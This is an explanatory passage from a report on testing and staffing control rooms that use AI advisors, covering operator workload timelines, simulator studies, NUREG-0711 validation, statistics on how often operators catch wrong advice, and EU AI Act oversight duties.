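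| The valve control moves away from the advice and shows which pump seals would lose water | Separates agreeing from acting | 6 seconds |

If the leak is really in section A and a drifting meter has misled the advisor, the flow readings will still support B. The fourth change is most likely to reveal the error, because the monitor near A is rising when a leak in B should leave it steady. An operator who notices this can trip the reactor or send someone to look without working out why the advisor was wrong.

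The changes together take 38 seconds of the operator's time, even when the advice is right. That delay is probably acceptable when the crew has three minutes before it has to trip the reactor, but it may not be when the crew has one minute. In that case, designers should drop the first judgement and the second cause before the other changes, since those two take up to 15 seconds together and neither shows the operator the reading that contradicts the advice.

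## How is workload analysed when an AI advisor is added?

The redesigned panel takes up to 38 seconds of an operator's time. Whether the crew can spare that depends on what else they have to do before they must trip the reactor. Engineers work this out with task analysis, which lists what each person has to do, and timeline analysis, which shows whether there is time to do it. An AI advisor complicates both analyses because the amount of work depends on whether its advice is right, and the crew doesn't know that until someone has checked.

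### From a list of tasks to a timeline

1. List the tasks. For the charging leak, the crew has to notice that something is wrong, find the leaking section, close the right valve and confirm that the levels recover. An advisor adds reading the advice, checking it and, if it is wrong, diagnosing the leak by hand after all. The last of these is easy to leave out, because the advisor is supposed to make it unnecessary.
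2. Break each task into steps small enough to time. One line of a procedure can hide a lot of work. When Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, mapped a Chinese reactor's shutdown procedure onto its screens, one group of valve checks took 11 interactions in a row.
3. Estimate how long each step takes, using simulator recordings, the judgement of experienced operators or a computer model of a person reading and clicking. Waiting for a pump to respond or a colleague to answer the radio counts too.
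4. Lay the steps on a timeline with one row for each crew member. The rows show when two jobs fall to the same person at once, and when the panel operator can do nothing until the field operator reports back.
5. Divide the time required by the time available, both for the whole event and for its busiest stretches. Anyone above 100% cannot finish. Someone at 90% may not finish either if the estimates are rough.
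6. Run the event in a simulator and correct the estimates.

### Twelve minutes for the leak

Suppose the leak is slow enough that the crew has 12 minutes from the first sign until they have to trip the reactor. The times in the table are illustrative and cover only the panel operator's work on the leak. The two-minute check includes looking at the radiation monitors and the sump level and making a short radio call to the field.

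| Case | Minutes of work | Total | Share of 12 minutes | Chance of running over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | Detect 1, diagnose 5, act 3 | 9 | 75% | 15% |
| Advice followed unchecked | Detect 1, read 0.5, act 3 | 4.5 | 38% | Under 0.1% |
| Correct advice, checked | Detect 1, read 0.5, check 2, act 3 | 6.5 | 54% | 1% |
| Wrong advice, caught | Detect 1, read 0.5, check 2, diagnose 5, act 3 | 11.5 | 96% | 44% |
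| Wrong advice, caught, and two more suggestions to check | As above, plus 2 for each suggestion | 15.5 | 129% | 82% |

The last column allows for the fact that people don't always take the same time. Xiao and colleagues, citing guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), assume that the time required follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.28. If half of all attempts take less than m minutes, the chance of needing more than 12 is

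P(T > 12) = 1 − Φ(ln(12/m) / 0.28)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table uses each total as m.

A timeline measures how long a task takes but not whether the outcome is correct, so following the advice unchecked looks best by a wide margin. When the advice is wrong, an operator who follows it closes the wrong valve in 4.5 minutes. A supplier who quotes the saving from 9 minutes to 4.5 is assuming that operators don't check the advice.

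An operator who catches wrong advice has spent 2.5 minutes on it and must then start the diagnosis. That leaves half a minute to spare, which slightly slower work would use up. The five-minute estimate for diagnosis could be too high, since the check may already have produced useful clues, or too low if the operator finds it hard to let go of the advisor's first answer.

In the last row, the advisor responds to the rejection by proposing another section and then a faulty meter. Each suggestion might be reasonable, but together they take more time than the crew has. A plant could avoid this by having the advisor withhold further suggestions after a rejection unless the operator asks for them.

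### How an average saving can mislead a staffing decision

If the advisor is wrong 5% of the time, and the operator checks every piece of advice and catches every error, the leak takes 6.75 minutes of work on average, a quarter less than without an advisor. The advisor in this example would save time on average as long as it was wrong less than half the time.

The overall chance of running over also falls, from 15% to less than 4%, so on these numbers the advisor is well worth having. But about 60% of the remaining overruns come from the 5% of cases in which the advice is wrong. An analyst who looked only at an average over many leaks would see a comfortable crew and little sign of this problem.

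It is dangerous for a company to use the average to decide how many operators it needs. Suppose the same 12 minutes also include 4.5 minutes of other panel work, such as watching the pressuriser level and dealing with other alarms. Without an advisor, the work takes 13.5 minutes, which is too much for one operator. With an advisor, it takes 11.25 minutes on average, or 94% of the time available, so a manager might conclude that the second operator is no longer necessary. But when the advice is wrong, the work takes 16 minutes. Two operators sharing it evenly would each be busy for 67% of the time available, while a single operator would need 133% of it.

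The second operator provided the spare capacity to handle wrong advice. A single operator could still trip the reactor, so the likely result is an avoidable shutdown rather than an accident. But a plant that installed the advisor to avoid shutdowns would gain less than it expected. It would be safer to base staffing on the case in which the advice is wrong.

Cutting staff is tempting because freeing operators is one of the main attractions of automation. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues note in *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, a report for the NRC, that the freed capacity would allow one crew to run several reactors.

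### Measuring workload in a simulator

A timeline can be wrong about how long a task takes, and it gives little information about how hard the task feels or whether the operator has attention to spare. Researchers measure these things in several ways.

| Measure | How it works | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | Operators rate six aspects of the work when it is over | Relies on memory and candour; one set of ratings can hide a short peak |
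| Questions during the task | An observer asks for a workload rating from 1 to 5, or asks what the plant is doing | Interrupts the work; too slow to follow rapid changes |
| Secondary task | Operators do a small extra job, and slower responses suggest that they have less capacity to spare | Adds work of its own; hard to match to the demands of the real job |
| Eye tracking | Special glasses record where operators look | People can look at a reading without taking it in |
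| Heart and brain sensors | Sensors record continuously without asking anything | Talking, moving, breathing and physical fitness also affect the signals |

According to Watkins and colleagues, many nuclear companies use NASA-TLX, and some may rely on it alone because the final validation tests leave little room for other measures. NASA-TLX depends on memory and treats attention as a single supply, although research suggests that people draw on several. An operator may be able to listen to the radio while watching a tank level, but not to read a procedure and an advisor's explanation at the same time. Two advisors with the same overall workload rating could therefore interfere with the crew's other work to very different degrees.

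Researchers have rarely used secondary tasks in nuclear studies. Watkins and colleagues describe one exception, a study by Hwang and others in which operators did mental arithmetic while shutting down a simulated reactor. Their arithmetic errors correlated with their NASA-TLX ratings, which suggests the two methods measured something in common.

### Students and former operators at the NRC's test facility

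The NRC set up its Human Performance Test Facility because much of its guidance on control rooms was based on research from other fields, such as aviation. Working crews are expensive and hard to recruit, so the facility trained university students to act as reactor operators on simplified panels.

*Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiments. Students did three kinds of task: checking that a control or instrument was in the right state, watching an instrument to detect a change, and operating a control. Detection was the hardest and produced the highest workload, whichever display the students used and whichever operator role they played.

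This is a good argument for software that monitors instruments, such as alarm prediction. But an operator who has to notice when that software goes wrong is still doing a kind of detection.

The facility then tested former licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. Another former operator, who was on the research team, directed them to keep the runs as similar as possible. Watkins and colleagues summarise the operators' workload as comparable to the students', with some differences in the details. This result supports using students for cheap early tests of checking, watching and operating controls. It does not extend to diagnosis, the largest item in the leak timeline, which Hughes and colleagues left out because students lack the necessary knowledge.

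A later experiment at the facility added automation. Watkins and colleagues had 45 students work through a simplified emergency procedure for a loss of electrical power, while researchers played the other two members of the crew. Software assessed each of the 25 steps and was wrong on two. In one version, students had to approve or override every assessment. In the other, the software carried on unless they objected within a set time. As a secondary task, the students watched 12 gauges and tapped any that fell below 20%.

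Students responded faster when the software carried on by itself, averaging 7.3 seconds instead of 8.8, but also felt more time pressure, rating it 28 out of 100 instead of 19. Their overall NASA-TLX ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers had expected more automation to reduce workload, and suggest that keeping track of the time left to object may have increased it. If so, any advisor that gives operators a countdown could have the same effect. All the ratings were low, though, so it is unclear how much this would matter in practice.

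The measures of workload also disagreed. Students rated detection the most demanding task when they had to approve each step, and the least demanding when they didn't. Detection appeared relatively easy on two types of brain-wave signal but hardest on a third. Response times on the gauges did not differ significantly between the two versions. A plant using only one of these measures could have drawn a clear conclusion that another would have contradicted.

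The experiment measured performance only by response time, so it can't show how often students accepted the two wrong assessments. Faster responses could mean that the software helped them or that they checked less.

Other nuclear studies also suggest that automation's effect on workload depends on the task. Watkins and colleagues cite one by Jou and others, where automation reduced workload while operators shut down a reactor but not while they reset alarms. In another, by Huang and others, automatic resetting was faster and took less effort, yet experienced operators preferred to do it by hand.

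### A new steam system at Idaho National Laboratory

A workload test by Ulrich, Lew and colleagues (2021), reported in *Dynamic Human-in-the-Loop Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Thermal Power Dispatch System Demonstration*, shows how much a simulator can add to a timeline. They tested a proposed system that would let a reactor sell heat by diverting up to 15% of the steam from the turbine to a nearby hydrogen plant when demand for electricity was low. The test involved no AI, but the system gave operators a new display to watch and new decisions to make, as an AI advisor would. Two retired operators, each with decades of experience, worked through 15 scenarios.

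To bring the system into use, the operators opened a valve in small increments while the turbine's output fell. They had to match the valve opening to the fall in output, because a mismatch would make the reactor's control rods move. Crews would have to do this every day, and the designers wanted it to take 10 minutes. At the slowest rate tested, it took 54 minutes after 16 minutes of preparation. The fastest run, which returned the steam to the turbine, took 15 minutes after 13 minutes of preparation.

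Analysts could have predicted part of this with a simple timeline. The turbine had to shed about 215 megawatts, which takes 43 minutes at 5 megawatts a minute, however quickly the operators work. Even at 20 megawatts a minute, the fastest rate tested, it takes nearly 11 minutes, so no crew could have met the target at any of these rates.

Where the operators looked would have been harder to predict. Eye tracking showed that they spent most of their time on the new display and neglected much of the rest of the plant, even in their fourth such run. During one run, an alarm on the new display itself lit up for about 15 seconds and neither operator looked at it. An advice panel could absorb attention in the same way.

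The most useful result for analysing an AI advisor comes from a different set of scenarios, in which a tube burst in one of the steam generators. When the new system shut itself off, the operators had time to start the emergency injection of cooling water by hand, as they preferred to. In another run, the button for shutting the system off failed. The operator lost time trying to make the button work, and the automatic safety system started the injection a few seconds before the crew could. The plant stayed safe, but the crew had less control over events. Pressing a button is normally trivial, but this failure mattered because it happened just when the crew had a serious fault to deal with. Wrong advice about a leak would also come at such a time.

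Ulrich and colleagues concluded that manual control of the daily change would require an extra operator, and that plants would need to automate it to avoid adding one. The need for an extra operator is plausible but not well tested. Two people did work that would normally take place in a control room with a crew of about five, and the study did not compare crews of different sizes.

The operators' ratings give another reason to keep a margin. They rated their own performance as nearly perfect in most scenarios, even when the workload was moderate. Performance seemed to drop only when their ratings of mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration averaged about 7 out of 10. If performance holds up until people are close to their limit and then falls suddenly, good results in routine runs are a poor guide to how near the limit a crew is. But self-ratings from two people can't establish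 such a threshold. The observers' ratings were no more dependable, since the observers disagreed about what had helped or hindered the operators.

### Too little to do

Automating the steam valve would save the operators from adjusting it, but they would then have to watch it. The NRC's reviewers look for designs that minimise underload as well as overload, because people with little to do get bored and miss things. Watkins and colleagues note that long periods of watching can also be stressful and produce high workload ratings. An operator who rates a quiet shift as hard work may therefore be right, even though the timeline shows almost no tasks.

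Suppose a refinery operator spends 20 minutes of each hour on minor upsets and routine readings, and an AI advisor reduces this to 5. The share of the hour spent on these tasks falls from 33% to 8%, which a timeline analysis with only an upper limit on workload would count as an improvement. But when a serious fault coincides with wrong advice, the operator has to go from almost no work to a full workload within a minute or two, with less up-to-date knowledge of the plant. Qing and others, also cited by Watkins and colleagues, found that more automated procedures reduced workload compared with paper ones but also reduced situation awareness.

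It is hard to say how much work is too little, and a short simulator run is unlikely to reveal that operators are underloaded. Watkins and colleagues suggest longer test scenarios to expose lapses of attention. They also report a general preference for intermediate levels of automation, which leave operators enough work to stay involved. An AI advisor is at such a level if operators check its advice, but operators who only approve the advice are close to being monitors.

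### Estimating workload as it happens

All these methods study workload before or after the event. NuHF-Claw, a research system from Tsinghua University, is meant to estimate workload while the crew is working. One part matches each line of a procedure to the places on the screen where the operator has to click. A second runs those steps through ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, to estimate how long they take and how demanding they are. A third uses a language model to estimate the probability of an error from the conditions the operator faces.

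The system then combines these estimates into a single measure of risk. If the risk is low, it may help the operator move between screens. If the risk is high, it may only suggest actions, explain the danger and wait for the operator's approval.

The validation so far is thin. Xiao and colleagues tested the system with graduate students carrying out one shutdown procedure in a simulator. They mention three students when describing the method but six when discussing the results. They say the predictions explain more than 90% of the variation in the data and agree with the students' NASA-TLX ratings, but they do not show either comparison. They also do not compare the predicted error probabilities with the errors people made.

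An overall workload score can also hide high scores on individual measures. In the model's published predictions, the busiest of three operators scored the maximum of 100 for mental demand, time pressure and effort. The overall score was only about 56, because predicted physical demand and frustration were low and predicted performance was good, so a warning set to go off at an overall score of 70 would not have been triggered.

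The language-model part is also slow, taking up to 150 seconds to assess a complex situation, a fifth of the time available to respond to the leak. An operator could read the advice, check it and find it wrong before the estimate arrives. Xiao and colleagues plan to make the system faster and test it with working crews.

Using a language model to judge the risk also weakens the claim that the system limits the dangers of language models, because a mistaken judgement could let a bad suggestion through. When the system concludes that an operator is overloaded, it asks them for approval. This keeps the decision with the operator, but in the worst leak case it would add another check for someone who already needs 129% of the available time.

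## How is the interface tested with operators before it goes into service?

Timelines and display guidelines rest on assumptions about what operators will do, and a plant can check those assumptions only by watching operators use the interface. The nuclear industry has the most developed procedure for this. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews a plant's human factors work against NUREG-0711, its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012). The main test in this document is integrated system validation, in which trained crews respond to realistic events in a simulator to show that people, interface and procedures work together safely. The document has no section on AI, so a plant installing an AI advisor has to work out how to apply it.

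### Twelve elements, applied to the leak advisor

NUREG-0711 divides the work into 12 elements. The second column of the table applies each one to an advisor for the charging leak.

| Element | What it contributes for an AI advisor |
|---|---|
| Programme management | A team with the authority to get design problems fixed, and a log that tracks each problem |
| Operating experience review | Known errors of this advisor and of similar tools elsewhere |
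| Function analysis and allocation | A decision on who diagnoses the leak, who chooses the valve and who takes over when the advisor fails |
| Task analysis | A list of the readings an operator needs to check the advice, as well as to act on it |
| Staffing and qualifications | Enough people for the case in which the advice is wrong |
| Important human actions | A judgement on whether closing the valve or tripping the reactor is among the actions that matter most for safety |
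| Interface design | The advice panel, and signs that tell the crew when the advisor or a sensor has failed |
| Procedure development | Steps that say when to use the advice and what to do if it contradicts the procedure |
| Training | Practice in recognising and managing the advisor's failures |
| Verification and validation | Checks of the finished design, first on paper and then with crews |
| Design implementation | Confirmation that the advisor in the plant is the version that passed the tests |
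| Human performance monitoring | Evidence that crews still perform as well years later |

The passage that comes closest to covering wrong AI advice is in the material on interface design. It calls for the applicant to work out how automation failures and degraded instruments would affect the staff, and gives the example of a failing sensor that makes operators think the plant has a disturbance. A false leak diagnosis caused by a drifting flow meter fits that example almost exactly, but a made-up cause from a language model while all the equipment works normally fits less well. An applicant who read the passage literally might leave that second case out.

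Plants put more effort into some changes than others. *Development of an Assessment Methodology* (Kovesdi, Spielman and colleagues, 2021) sets out a process for adopting advanced automation that includes screening each change and grading how much human factors work it needs. An advisor's grade should depend on what an operator might do after reading its panel. A plant could easily grade it too low because it adds only one panel and doesn't move any valves.

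### Early trials with prototypes

If operators don't notice the advice, the problem is expensive to fix when it is first found in the final validation, so NUREG-0711 covers two kinds of earlier test. Trade-off evaluations compare design options, such as a mouse and a touch screen, on factors like speed and fatigue. Performance-based tests measure how well people perform with a design, and can include their opinions of it.

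In an early trial of an advisor, an experimenter can write the advice beforehand and send it to the screen at the right moment. The trial then needs no working AI, and the experimenter has full control over when the advice is wrong. The simulator and the operators are harder to arrange. Training simulators copy one plant exactly, and engineers can't easily reconfigure them to try out a new interface, according to Hall, Joe and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory*. A 1992 survey cited in the paper found that plants also used these simulators heavily, for an average of 2,000 hours a year, or about 38 hours a week. Research simulators such as the one at Idaho National Laboratory show the control panels on large touch screens, so they can imitate different control rooms.

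A trial in that laboratory shows how few operators researchers may have to work with. For *Full Scale Evaluation of How Task-Based Overview Displays Impact Operator Workload*, Spielman, Hill and colleagues (2016) recruited seven laboratory employees who had been nuclear operators in the US Navy but no longer worked in operations. Each crew took part for three days, training for the first two and then completing four test scenarios. Crews worked both with and without the new displays, in an order that varied between crews.

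The scenarios would suit tests of an AI advisor because most began with a "masking fault", a smaller problem that occupies the crew before the main one. In one, a charging line leaks slowly, and while the crew decides whether the plant can keep running, a main steam line breaks. In another, a pressuriser instrument suddenly reads low while a second instrument still reads correctly. An experimenter could connect an advisor to only the failed instrument and see whether the crew checks the other one. A trial with seven people can expose a bad layout, but it is too small to give a useful estimate of how often operators catch the advisor's errors.

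### Checking the design against guidelines

The finished design goes through two checks before crews test it. One of them, task support verification, compares the interface with the list of what operators need for their tasks. If a control is missing, a reading is not precise enough or a display serves no task, the applicant records a "human engineering discrepancy", assesses it and corrects it if it is important enough. NRC staff then review how the applicant handled these discrepancies.

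This check can find a missing display only if the task list includes a step that needs it. A panel without the radiation monitors passes if the list for the leak contains only "read the advice, close the valve", but fails if the list also includes "compare the advice with a reading the advisor did not use".

Design verification compares the interface with guidelines such as NUREG-0700. Under NUREG-0711, a feature is acceptable only if every instance of it complies fully, and one discrepancy should make the applicant consider whether there are more like it. Verification is a good way to find a mislabelled valve or a colour that clashes with the alarms, but it can't show whether an operator will believe a wrong diagnosis.

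### Crews and scenarios for the final validation

The NRC's method for integrated system validation goes back to *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997). For a change to an existing plant, NRC reviewers now expect a validation if the change may alter what operators do, make their tasks more demanding or interfere with the rest of the interface. Minor changes may not need one. An advisor that diagnoses leaks and proposes which valves to operate alters what operators do, so reviewers would expect a validation.

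The people who run the validation must never have belonged to the design team, although they may work for the same company. The crews should be licensed operators, not instructors or engineers, and should vary in experience and age as the real workforce does. The applicant should also consider the smallest crew the plant allows. The applicant may not use anyone who took part in earlier evaluations or pick crews known to be good. A plant with only a few crews has to decide early which ones will help with the prototypes, because those crews can't take part in the validation.

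Participants get the same training as ordinary staff, without rehearsing the test scenarios, until their performance stops improving. That point is hard to identify with an AI advisor, because an operator may use the panel fluently after a day while their trust in the advisor keeps changing for months.

The applicant can't test every event, so it samples them by plant condition, type of task and circumstances that make errors likely, such as a sudden rush of work after a quiet period. The sample should include problems that procedures don't fully cover. NUREG-0711 gives the example of a burst steam generator tube when the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it have failed. The remaining signs are slight changes in pressure and level, which could have other causes.

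The document also warns against choosing too many scenarios that are easy to run, likely to end well or familiar from textbooks. Textbook accidents would be especially misleading in tests of an AI advisor because its designers have probably prepared it for them.

Every crew should get a similar range of scenarios, in varying order. When there are few crews, deliberate balancing works better than random assignment, which could give one crew all the hard events. The testers also script what people outside the control room will say. In the leak scenario, whoever plays the field operator has to know how long the walk to the pipe takes. If they report water on the floor immediately, the crew gets its best independent evidence too early and the test becomes too easy.

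### What counts as a pass

The applicant has to state in advance which measures decide whether the design passes and which only help to explain the result. For the leak, a pass might require the crew to isolate the leak or trip the reactor in time without losing the water supply to the pump seals. The measures that help to explain the result would include situation awareness, workload and how long the crew took to find the right display. If two measures of the same thing disagree, the applicant has to find out why.

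Each measure also needs a criterion for acceptable performance. The criterion can come from an engineering requirement, a benchmark system already considered acceptable, the record of many earlier systems or expert judgement.

The catch rate does not fit neatly into this scheme. Suppose a crew closes the wrong valve on the advisor's recommendation, sees the seal flow drop and reopens the valve within a minute. The crew passes because no plant limit was crossed, even though it followed wrong advice. With slightly worse luck, it would have failed the test for the same mistake. It would be sensible to record every piece of wrong advice that a crew follows as a discrepancy, even if the plant came to no harm.

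If a crew fails on a pass-or-fail measure, the applicant must resolve the problem before the design is accepted. The applicant should analyse whether several small discrepancies add up to a serious one, and whether they point to a wider fault. The applicant then tests the solution, generally with the method used to find the problem.

A retest of an AI advisor should include a wrong diagnosis that neither the designers nor the crew have seen. If the designers only retrained the model to diagnose that particular leak correctly, the advisor would pass the scenario, but the crew would be just as likely to follow its next wrong diagnosis.

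### Six kinds of bad advice

NUREG-0711 calls for scenarios with failed instruments, displays and automation, but it doesn't list scenarios for AI advisors. The following six scenarios would cover the main ways advice on the leak could go wrong.

| The advice is | What happens in the simulator | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong but plausible | The leak is in section A; the advisor marks B and gives a coherent reason | Catch rate |
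| Missing | The leak is in A; the advisor's diagram shows no fault | Time until the crew starts looking for a leak |
| Late | The advisor marks A correctly, but only after five minutes | Time to isolate the leak or trip, and whether the crew waited for the advice |
| In conflict with the procedure | The procedure calls for a trip; the advisor proposes closing a valve first | Share of crews that choose correctly, and minutes lost to the conflict |
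| Based on a failed sensor | A flow meter drifts, and both the advisor and the ordinary display use it | Catch rate, and time to recover if the crew closes the wrong valve |
| Changing | The advisor marks B, then A, then B again within three minutes | Number of valve movements the crew reverses, and time to a stable plant |

The simulator should also record any plant limits crossed in each run, such as a minimum pressuriser level, to show how much a missed error or a delay matters. Taking four minutes to recover may be safe in a slow leak but much too late in a fast one.

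The conflict scenario needs two versions, one in which the procedure is right and one in which the advisor is, so that crews can't pass by always siding with the same source. The validation also needs plenty of runs with correct advice, both to measure how often crews wrongly override it and to keep them from assuming that any advice in a test must be wrong.

In each scenario, testers should also have crews face the same leak without the advisor. Otherwise, if half the crews fail after wrong advice, the testers won't know whether the advisor misled the crews or the leak was hard to find. The present control room can serve as the benchmark. A crew can't diagnose the same leak afresh twice, so the comparison needs either different crews or pairs of equally difficult leaks.

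Even a large difference between the arms may be due to chance. Suppose 8 of 10 crews deal with the leak correctly without the advisor, but only 5 of 10 do when it gives wrong advice. If the advisor had no effect, a gap at least this wide would still occur about a third of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.35).

### What 20 clean trials show

Imagine that crews receive wrong advice in 20 independent trials and catch it every time. If the true probability of a miss is p, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that a clean record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

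p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent trials without a miss | The true miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Twenty perfect trials are compatible with operators missing one wrong diagnosis in seven. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a miss, or 473 with one miss. Even a design with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would have only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss.

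These figures assume that the trials are independent, but repeated trials with the same crew are not. For example, a crew with a sceptical supervisor may consistently catch errors that other crews miss. A common rough correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per crew and ρ is the correlation between results from the same crew. If five crews do four trials each and ρ is 0.5, the 20 trials count as about 8 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 14% to 31%.

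The correction also does not account for learning. In Manzey and colleagues' microworld, people who had seen the aid fail once were much less likely to follow its next wrong diagnosis. A crew's first encounter with wrong advice is therefore the best guide to what would happen in the plant, and testers should report those results separately. If each crew could provide only two useful trials, 299 trials would take 150 crews.

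Testing in stages makes the number of trials more manageable. The advisor can first be run without operators on hundreds of simulated leaks. If it diagnoses 299 independent leaks correctly, its error rate is probably below 1%. If crews then catch wrong advice in all of 20 independent trials, their miss rate is probably below 14%. Multiplying the two limits gives an upper limit of about 1.4 leaks in 1,000 in which the advisor is wrong and the crew follows it. Confidence that both limits hold is at least 90%, slightly lower than for either alone.

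This argument holds only if the simulated leaks resemble real ones and the planted errors resemble the advisor's own. The second condition is hard to meet, because testers have no mistakes to copy from an advisor that made none in 299 leaks. They would have to provoke some, for instance by feeding the advisor faulty sensor data.

Pooling operator trials from different stages also helps. Suppose crews caught every error in 40 independent prototype trials and again in 20 validation trials. Counting all 60 equally lowers the upper limit to 5%. Counting each prototype trial as half, because the interface has changed since, gives 7%. The testers should fix that weight before they see the final results, and they must include the trials that went badly. If they redesigned the panel after a failure, the earlier successes only partly apply to the new one.

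### Effects that take months to appear

A validation lasting a few days measures how crews perform with an advisor that is new to them. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects to separate this from what happens later. In an invented example, crews handle 80% of events correctly if they have never had the advisor, 90% when they first get it, 84% after six months of use, and 74% if it is then switched off.

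| Effect | Comparison | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against never having had it | +10 points |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | −6 points |
| Global | Long use against never having had it | +4 points |
| Skilling | Advisor removed after long use against never having had it | −6 points |

A short validation would detect only the gain of 10 points. To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. One group always has the algorithm, one never has it, one gets it at staggered dates, and one starts with it and loses it at staggered dates. At any time, the researchers can compare new users, long-term users, people who have just lost the algorithm and people who have never had it.

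A simpler trial would decide at random, for each event, whether to show the advice. Wang and Baiocchi show that this gives biased results if behaviour changes with exposure to the advice. Suppose, as in their model of growing automation bias, that constant use eventually makes people 20 percentage points more likely to follow the advice, right or wrong. A trial that shows the advice in half the events would capture only half of that increase, so it would overstate the eventual rate at which operators catch wrong advice by about 10 points.

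The better design needs many people. Its most basic version needs two decision-makers for every time period, so a trial with five periods needs at least ten, one for each pattern of use. Members of a crew also influence each other, so a control-room trial would have to count each crew as one decision-maker. In the researchers' simulations of automation bias, their design estimated the overall effect better than the simpler one only above roughly 175 decision-makers when the bias grew strongly, and above about 3,700 when it grew weakly. No single plant could run a trial that large. A group of plants might manage a reduced version during their regular simulator training, but only if they all kept the same version of the advisor throughout, because the method assumes that the algorithm does not change.

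### When the model changes after validation

Suppliers of AI software like to update it often, and an update can change the advisor's mistakes while the screen looks exactly the same. The NRC's criteria for revalidation, which concern operators' tasks and the demands on them, can cover this case if the plant accepts that a new pattern of errors changes the task of checking. A plant could agree with its supplier that any of the following triggers a retest:

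- The new version gives a different diagnosis in any safety-relevant case from a fixed test set.
- Its overall error rate changes noticeably in either direction.
- It uses different sensors, or covers faults it did not cover before.
- The timing, wording or stated confidence of its advice changes.
- The supplier replaces the language model that words the diagnosis, even if the diagnosis comes from elsewhere.
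- The plant changes equipment or procedures that the advisor relies on.

An improvement belongs on the list because operators can make a better advisor less useful by continuing to reject its advice at the old rate. This follows from the break-even ratio.

The retest can start with a simple comparison, in which engineers run the old and new versions on the same recorded and simulated events and collect the cases where they differ. If the differences are small and harmless, this may be enough. If the new version makes a new kind of mistake, crews should face that mistake in the simulator. A full validation makes sense when the advisor takes on a new function, such as proposing valve movements when it previously only named faults. The plant should keep the validated version running until the retest is complete, so the supplier must not be able to update it remotely.

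### What monitoring can replace

Under NUREG-0711, plants should track trends in human performance, investigate the causes of any decline and correct it before it affects safety. Training simulators can provide some of the evidence, and plants aren't expected to repeat the full validation periodically. They should monitor the most important actions most closely.

Plant records can show how often operators accept an advisor's advice, how long they take and whether the advisor is getting worse as the plant ages. They can also reveal problems that no test included, such as crews switching the panel off on night shifts. But they are a poor source for the catch rate. If the advisor made one diagnosis a week and 1% were wrong, a wrong one would occur about every two years, and collecting 299 of them would take about 575 years.

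The records would also overstate how often operators catch errors. If operators receive ten wrong diagnoses, catch six and follow four, perhaps only one of the four causes enough trouble for anyone to investigate. The plant would then count six catches out of seven known errors, or 86%, when the true catch rate was 60%. Unannounced wrong advice in simulator training avoids both problems, so it has to remain part of the monitoring.

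### Lighter testing in refineries and on the grid

Refineries and grid operators generally test new control-room software without a review of this kind. ISO 11064, which gives international guidance for control centres in any industry, has a part on evaluation and recommends verification and validation throughout the design process, as NUREG-0711 notes. But companies have more freedom to decide how many operators to test and what counts as a pass. They typically check that the software works with the control system, train the operators and run a pilot. Honeywell ran pilots of its alarm-prediction assistant in live operation.

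A lighter procedure is easier to defend where a mistake would reduce production than where it could damage a reactor, though refineries and grids can have serious accidents too. Alarms and minor upsets also happen often enough at refineries and grids to provide real test data within months. A refinery could first record the advisor's advice without showing it to anyone, which would reveal false alarms and missed events at no risk to the plant. It could then introduce the advisor one console at a time, using the remaining consoles for comparison.

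The silent period doesn't show how operators respond to wrong advice, and a live pilot can't safely include planted errors. To test those responses, a refinery or grid operator still needs a simulator, even if it is only a desktop version with a few consoles and an instructor who controls what the advisor shows.

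## What do regulators and standards require?

A refinery that tests its AI advisor only lightly may not be breaking any rule. Most of the law that applies to control rooms was written before AI advisors existed, and the newer rules mainly require a competent person to oversee the AI. None of the rules described here sets a minimum share of the AI's errors that operators must catch.

### What the EU AI Act asks of suppliers and plants

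The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Its strictest duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. One of these duties, human oversight, binds the provider, which is usually the supplier. The current text, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says that providers must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people in charge must be able to:

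- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The old advice panel for the charging leak, which showed "94% confidence" and a button to close the valve, could probably pass if the supplier added a notice about automation bias and a way to dismiss the advice.

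The EU's AI Act names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. They argue that the Act puts the duty on the wrong party. It requires the supplier to make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system and depends partly on motivation and working conditions that the supplier doesn't control.

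Requiring awareness may also not be enough, since a warning alone did very little for the participants in Bahner and colleagues' experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier also quote a warning from a European Parliament opinion that people working with AI miss chances to refine their skills. The final Act's recitals, the passages that explain the law's purpose, don't include that warning.

Article 26 binds the deployer, here the company running the plant. The company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It could meet all of these duties without ever showing its operators an example of a wrong diagnosis.

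### When is an advisor a "safety component"?

These duties apply to a control-room advisor only if it is high-risk. In critical infrastructure, an advisor is high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. This covers power stations and grids in principle. Refineries and chemical works are not on the list, but an advisor there could still be high-risk as a safety component of a product that EU safety law regulates.

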